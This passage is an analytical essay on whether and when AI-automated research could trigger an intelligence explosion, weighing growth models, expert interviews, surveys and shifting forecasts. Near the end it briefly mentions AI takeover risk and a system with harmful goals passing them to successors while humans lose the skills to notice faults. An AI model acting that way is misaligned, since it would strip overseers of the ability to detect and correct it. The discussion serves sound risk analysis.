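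He was much more hopeful about biology. He predicted that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological and medical progress into 5 to 10 years. One of his reasons was that a few discoveries account for much of the progress, and researchers could have made some of them far earlier. Scientists had known about the bacterial defence system CRISPR since the 1980s but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes, and much of that delay seems to have come from a lack of thought.

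Amodei's tenfold figure is a guess, not the output of a model. Someone who thinks trials and regulation take up most of the time in medicine should expect less, at least at first. Amodei answers that limits which look fixed in the short run give way later, because intelligent agents find quicker experiments, build better instruments and persuade people to change bad rules.

Others think he understates what intelligence can do with little data. Yudkowsky had argued in *That Alien Message* (2008) that people use their observations very inefficiently. He claimed that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

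Considering a hypothesis is much easier than knowing that it is true. Three video frames of a falling apple fit Newton's theory, but they fit countless other theories equally well. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, and Einstein explained the difference in 1915. A better thinker could perhaps have avoided most of that 56-year delay. But the discrepancy was only 43 seconds of arc per century, about a hundredth of a degree, and finding it took long and careful observation that no thinker could have skipped.

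The returns to intelligence differ between fields. They should be high in mathematics, where a researcher needs little from the outside world, and lower where each answer depends on a slow experiment. AI research lies in between, because its experiments run on computers but use a lot of compute.

### How far software could improve

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) try to estimate how much AI software could improve. They start from an AI that can do all of AI research and assume that the supply of chips stays fixed. Their model depends mainly on how much this AI initially speeds up research, the returns to research, and how far software is from its maximum efficiency.

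By one estimate, software efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 powers of ten. At the low end, the final software would do the same work with a millionth of the compute, and at the high end, with a ten-quadrillionth.

One way to estimate how much more efficient AI software could become is to compare it with the human brain. At Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 30 years, while outside estimates put the training of some leading models in 2025 above 10<sup>26</sup>. People learn some things better than those models do, so software at least 100 times as efficient seems possible. However, the comparison overstates the brain's efficiency because it ignores what evolution built in before birth. To estimate gains beyond the brain's efficiency, Davidson interviewed people about possible improvements and asked them to guess how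 large each would be.

Davidson and Houlden ran their model many times with different values for the three quantities. They concluded that an explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but that it was fairly unlikely (about 20%) to compress more than ten. A "year of progress" includes gains from both chips and software at their recent pace. In the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, efficiency triples and compute grows 3.3-fold each year, which makes a year of progress a roughly tenfold gain. Three years would then be a thousandfold gain, and ten years a ten-billion-fold gain.

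The assumed limit therefore matters a great deal. On that conversion, software must be able to improve by at least ten orders of magnitude for a run to compress ten years of progress, however fast the research goes. The 20% would rise if the limit were higher. Davidson has called these estimates especially speculative and accepted that the real uncertainty is much wider than the model's range, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

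The limit affects timing much less when improvement accelerates. In the worked case with *r* = 2, where the first doubling takes a year, the first ten doublings take 40 months and all later ones together take about one month. An improvement of six powers of ten requires 20 doublings, and one of 16 powers requires 53. The model therefore reaches either limit at almost the same date, although software at the higher limit is ten billion times as efficient as software at the lower one.

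Even if AI can do all the research, fixed compute might not allow enough experiments. And if the final software were a million times more efficient but its owner used that gain only to run more copies of the same system, they might still be unable to forecast the weather three months ahead.

### Ceilings below the ultimate one

Ord lists several ceilings that could stop an intelligence explosion, and most of them lie well below anything that physics or logic requires.

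Even the highest intelligence would have limits. An optimal reasoner would still need experiments to gain knowledge and could lose a game that favoured its opponent. It could not force a win at noughts and crosses, because a competent opponent can always draw.

Available resources set a lower limit. The Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy. If more energy and matter allow greater intelligence, a machine confined to the Solar System could not become as intelligent as one that could use many stars. Spreading to other stars is slow, since even a signal to the nearest one and back takes more than eight years.

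Improvement could stop even earlier because of limits in the technology. The best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than the best possible computer, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of the chip it runs on. A self-improving system that perfected both could still fall far short of Lloyd's laptop. It may stop improving sooner if its training data lacks the information needed for certain skills.

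Finally, the improvement may stall because of a weakness in the AI that began it. For example, the first system might be excellent at finding ideas that it can test in small models but never propose ideas whose value appears only in large models. If its successors inherit this weakness, they could run out of the first kind of idea and miss the second.

Ord criticises discussions that assume an intelligence explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence, and then treat the resulting machine as all-knowing or perfectly rational. Explosions that start from different systems could end at different levels. One might produce a machine somewhat better than the best human experts, and another a machine that no group of people could compete with.

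Early growth would give little warning of where the ceiling was. In the simplest model of growth that levels off, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the distance to the ceiling is already behind it:

growth rate = *k* × (1 − *A*/*K*)

Here *A* is the current level, *K* is the ceiling and *k* is the initial growth rate. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is 1% slower than it would be with no ceiling, a difference too small to detect in noisy data. At half the ceiling, growth is 50% slower, but only one doubling is left. A ceiling set by the technology might also be temporary, since a new kind of chip or learning algorithm, invented by people or machines, would raise *K* and let growth resume.

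## What researchers and forecasters expect

Nobody can calculate whether or when an intelligence explosion will happen, because the returns to research, the need for compute and the limits on improvement are all too uncertain. Forecasters have to rely partly on judgement, and people who know the technology well still disagree.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at a frontier AI company, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The researchers discussed how AI might automate AI research, whether companies would release such systems, and what the risks were.

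Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then takes over more and more of the research. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but many who accepted it were unsure that it would lead to explosive growth, and 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about such growth. Eleven people mentioned limits on compute and five mentioned limits on data. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate.

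Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements, while academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough. Company researchers said they discussed these scenarios regularly at work, with their leaders' encouragement, and had seen earlier objections proved wrong. One PhD student said that an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

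Each group has reasons to lean the way it does. Company researchers see unreleased models, but people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join those companies, and the companies need to impress investors. Academics have seen many promises about AI fail, and their profession rewards criticism, but they have less contact with the newest systems.

The sample cannot show how common either view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and they recruited ten of the 25 participants through professional contacts and recommendations. One author developed the categories alone, and Claude sorted the answers for the charts. The paper also gives inconsistent figures on secrecy. Its abstract says that 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use, while the main text says that half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected this.

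The researchers also suggested milestones that would show automated research was close. One professor proposed that AI write 10,000 lines of code without an error, enough to rewrite much of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. A year later, all 17 million lines of Lean in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed Lean's proof checker, but no comparable checker exists for PyTorch. AI may therefore have met the milestone as stated without gaining the ability the professor had in mind.

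### Surveys and an early forecast of acceleration

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers about the argument for an intelligence explosion. It described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast within five years. When asked in 2016 how likely this argument was to be broadly correct, 12% of respondents chose "quite likely", 17% "likely", 21% "about even", 24% "unlikely" and 26% "quite unlikely". In 2023, a majority chose "about even" or higher, compared with half in 2016.

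These answers don't include a date, because the question assumes a world in which AI already does nearly all the research. The question also covers technology in general, so someone who expected AI research to speed up tenfold while medicine and manufacturing lagged behind could reasonably answer "unlikely".

In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, gave 8%.

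METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This does not fulfil that forecast, because the estimate covers only one company and well-specified tasks, and includes acceleration from every cause. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI applied a similar measure to its own models in November and found only a small increase in their rate of progress. Still, a company that has doubled its pace needs to increase it by only another 50% to triple it, and the pilot's forecast runs until 2029. Anyone who gave a low probability because they expected no acceleration for years should now raise it.

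### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The best-known forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and AI research by 2027 and sets off an intelligence explosion. The group considered 2027 the most likely year, though some members expected it to take longer.

They then pushed their forecast back to the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relays a report in The Guardian. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the *International AI Safety Report*, said many others had also postponed their forecast dates as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were.

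Forecast dates moved earlier again in April 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Part of this change came from new measurements. Kokotajlo now thought the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him, so he lowered the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need to handle with 80% reliability from three years to one. That change alone removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new rate. The forecast therefore depends heavily on a requirement that nobody knows how to set.

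In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried to avoid this problem by extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract 1 from the speed-up and estimate how often the result doubles. For example, if AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the next three doublings make them 2, 3 and 5 times as fast. The new method hardly changed their dates.

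METR's November assessment changed them much more. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now focuses on a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development by a substantial amount.

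They used several methods:

| What the method assumes | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
| --- | --- |
| AI's skill at choosing research keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| The productivity gains that staff report keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic keeps automating its research at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
| Each ECI point keeps adding more to research than the last | July or December 2027 |
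| The group's own model is right, and AI already speeds up progress 1.7-fold | February 2027 |

Much of the data behind these methods comes from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The figure of 1.7 is an interpretation of METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the doubling at Anthropic. If AI caused only 44% of it, as Tadepalli's argument about research compute suggests, the figure would be about 1.4.

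A further weakness of the last row is that its February date comes from a small set of simulated futures that the model had treated as very unlikely. These are the futures in which the speed-up reached at least 1.7 by November. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave that less than a 4% chance. Using only these futures is reasonable if METR's estimate is right. The dates were later when the futures also had to have a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

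### What the dates refer to

Forecasts that sound similar often describe different events, which could be years apart. The blogger thezvi points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people use "timelines" for the time until an AI has certain abilities, takes over AI research, or affects the physical world, or until humans can no longer change what happens.

The definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher is exact but can be easy to misread, because a company could have one and still benefit from its human researchers. Suppose a company's AI could make three units of progress a month by itself, its researchers could make one without AI, and the two together could make five. The AI would meet the definition, because three is more than one, but dismissing the researchers would slow the company's progress by 40%.

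| Source | Event | Date or probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI builds its own successor with no human involvement | About 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
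| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 |

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave his estimate in remarks reported by The Decoder. OpenAI's date is a target, and a company may choose an ambitious target to motivate staff or attract investors. OpenAI could also meet its target while people still decide what the automated researcher works on, in which case the event Clark described would not yet have happened.

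The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives the latest dates, with a median of 2047 among superforecasters. Both medians apply only if such AI arrives before 2100. The panel's dates are two decades later than the AI Futures Project's, even though its threshold, outperforming nine in ten professionals, should be easier to reach than the project's, outperforming the top experts. The two groups therefore disagree about how fast AI will improve. The panel answered before METR's assessment, and the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

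Some forecasters disagree even when they use the same definition. thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now expect full superintelligence that year.

A forecast is hard to check when its terms are vaguely defined. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the term more precisely before judging the prediction, which it gave about a 6% chance of coming true.

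### A warning from 22 researchers

In September 2026, 22 researchers from universities, nonprofit groups and AI companies published a joint warning, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They think AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and that governments should prepare for an explosion even though the evidence is preliminary.

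In one of the paper's extrapolations, AI can automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. The extrapolation uses METR's time horizon, which at first doubled about every seven months but has doubled about every three since 2024. If AI can complete 16-hour tasks, it needs five more doublings to reach 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. That would take 15 months at the faster rate and 35 at the slower one.

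The extrapolation also assumes that success on METR's tasks carries over to real projects. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal work suggests that benchmarks overstate the length of real tasks AI can complete by a factor of about 33. Closing that gap would take about five doublings, or another 15 months even at the faster rate. Naam adds that the gap grew between June and October 2026.

Chan and colleagues also estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough computing capacity to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, or pieces of text, a day. In one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person a day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million. They assume that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's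 models and that OpenAI would use all of its capacity for research and none for customers.

One of their calculations starts from full automation and uses the standard growth equation with *λ* at 1.40 and *β* at 1.01, the averages from an earlier study of three areas of AI research. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, so what would now take a year takes about five weeks.

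The *λ* value of 1.40 is a reason for caution, because duplicated effort should normally keep *λ* at or below 1. It implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. If *λ* were 1 and *β* stayed the same, *r* would fall just below 1 and progress would not accelerate. If *λ* were 1 and the ratio *r* stayed at about 1.39 instead, *β* would be 0.72 and the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months.

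The underlying estimates are also very imprecise. The central values of *r* for the three areas run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% ranges extend below 1. Chan and colleagues omit shortages of compute and data, and they acknowledge that years of growing compute may have inflated the historical estimates. In the other direction, most estimates omit improvements made after pretraining, and better AI might contribute ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would find. The 17 months are therefore an example of what could happen after full automation, not a forecast of when full automation will arrive.

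Chan and colleagues warn about what such speed would do to society. AI could help design a virus and a vaccine equally fast, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient. As people did less of the research, they could lose the skills and opportunities to notice faults, and a system with harmful goals could pass them on to its successors. A government or company with a small lead could also make it decisive. Chan and colleagues accept that AI might become superhuman only in narrow fields, which would give society more time to respond.

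The 22 people who signed the warning have varied interests. Four, including Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, list an affiliation with OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth had already argued that automated research might overcome diminishing returns. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, list only universities and research institutes. The concern is therefore not confined to one company or discipline, but a group of people who all signed the same warning cannot show what most researchers think.

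### A small circle of forecasters

Many of the most alarming forecasts come from people who know one another and use the same evidence. Mother Jones reports that Cotra, who works at METR and thinks Anthropic has already reached dramatic acceleration, is married to Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board. According to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover within a year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Both may be right, but their forecasts are not independent the way two separate measurements would be.

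METR, which depends on AI companies for access, acknowledged in May that some of its staff had strong social ties to people who work at them. These ties could make its researchers reluctant to criticise the companies. They could also expose METR to beliefs common inside the companies, where many people already expect rapid progress.

The companies have money at stake, since predictions of rapid progress can attract investors, though they can also prompt regulation. Way Into AI describes a slide that Anthropic showed to potential shareholders, on which pretraining efficiency curves upward along an axis with no numbers. An investor could take the curve as evidence that progress is accelerating but couldn't calculate the acceleration from it.

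Critics have interests too. Mother Jones, which covers the sceptics sympathetically, discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright. Academics who have long dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion would have to admit a mistake if one began. Knowing these interests helps readers decide which claims need independent checks, but not which forecast is right.

### What happens if people slow development

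The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 applies only if nobody deliberately and substantially slows development. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance without such a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. The forecaster could correctly report either 60% or 45%, so two published forecasts may differ only because one includes the possibility of a slowdown.

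Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has since said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access. Evaluators can warn that development is going too fast, but their presence alone does not slow it.

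Amodei's other two steps face more opposition. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court.

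Competition makes a voluntary slowdown difficult because a company that stops alone may fall behind. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to develop ways to check that companies and countries keep agreements to slow down. They suggest that a government could limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, or require safety measures before a company expands its automated research. They also warn that a badly designed rule could let a government hold back every company except its favourite.

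Lifland and colleagues go further and call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. In November, California Governor Gavin Newsom proposed a cap on self-improving AI and an emergency power to shut systems down, according to Way Into AI, but neither is law.

How much a slowdown delays an intelligence explosion depends on which activities stop. If companies paused training new models for a year but kept buying chips at the recent rate, they would resume with about three times as much compute and could make up some of the lost time. If they also paused automated research or stopped adding chips, the delay would be longer.
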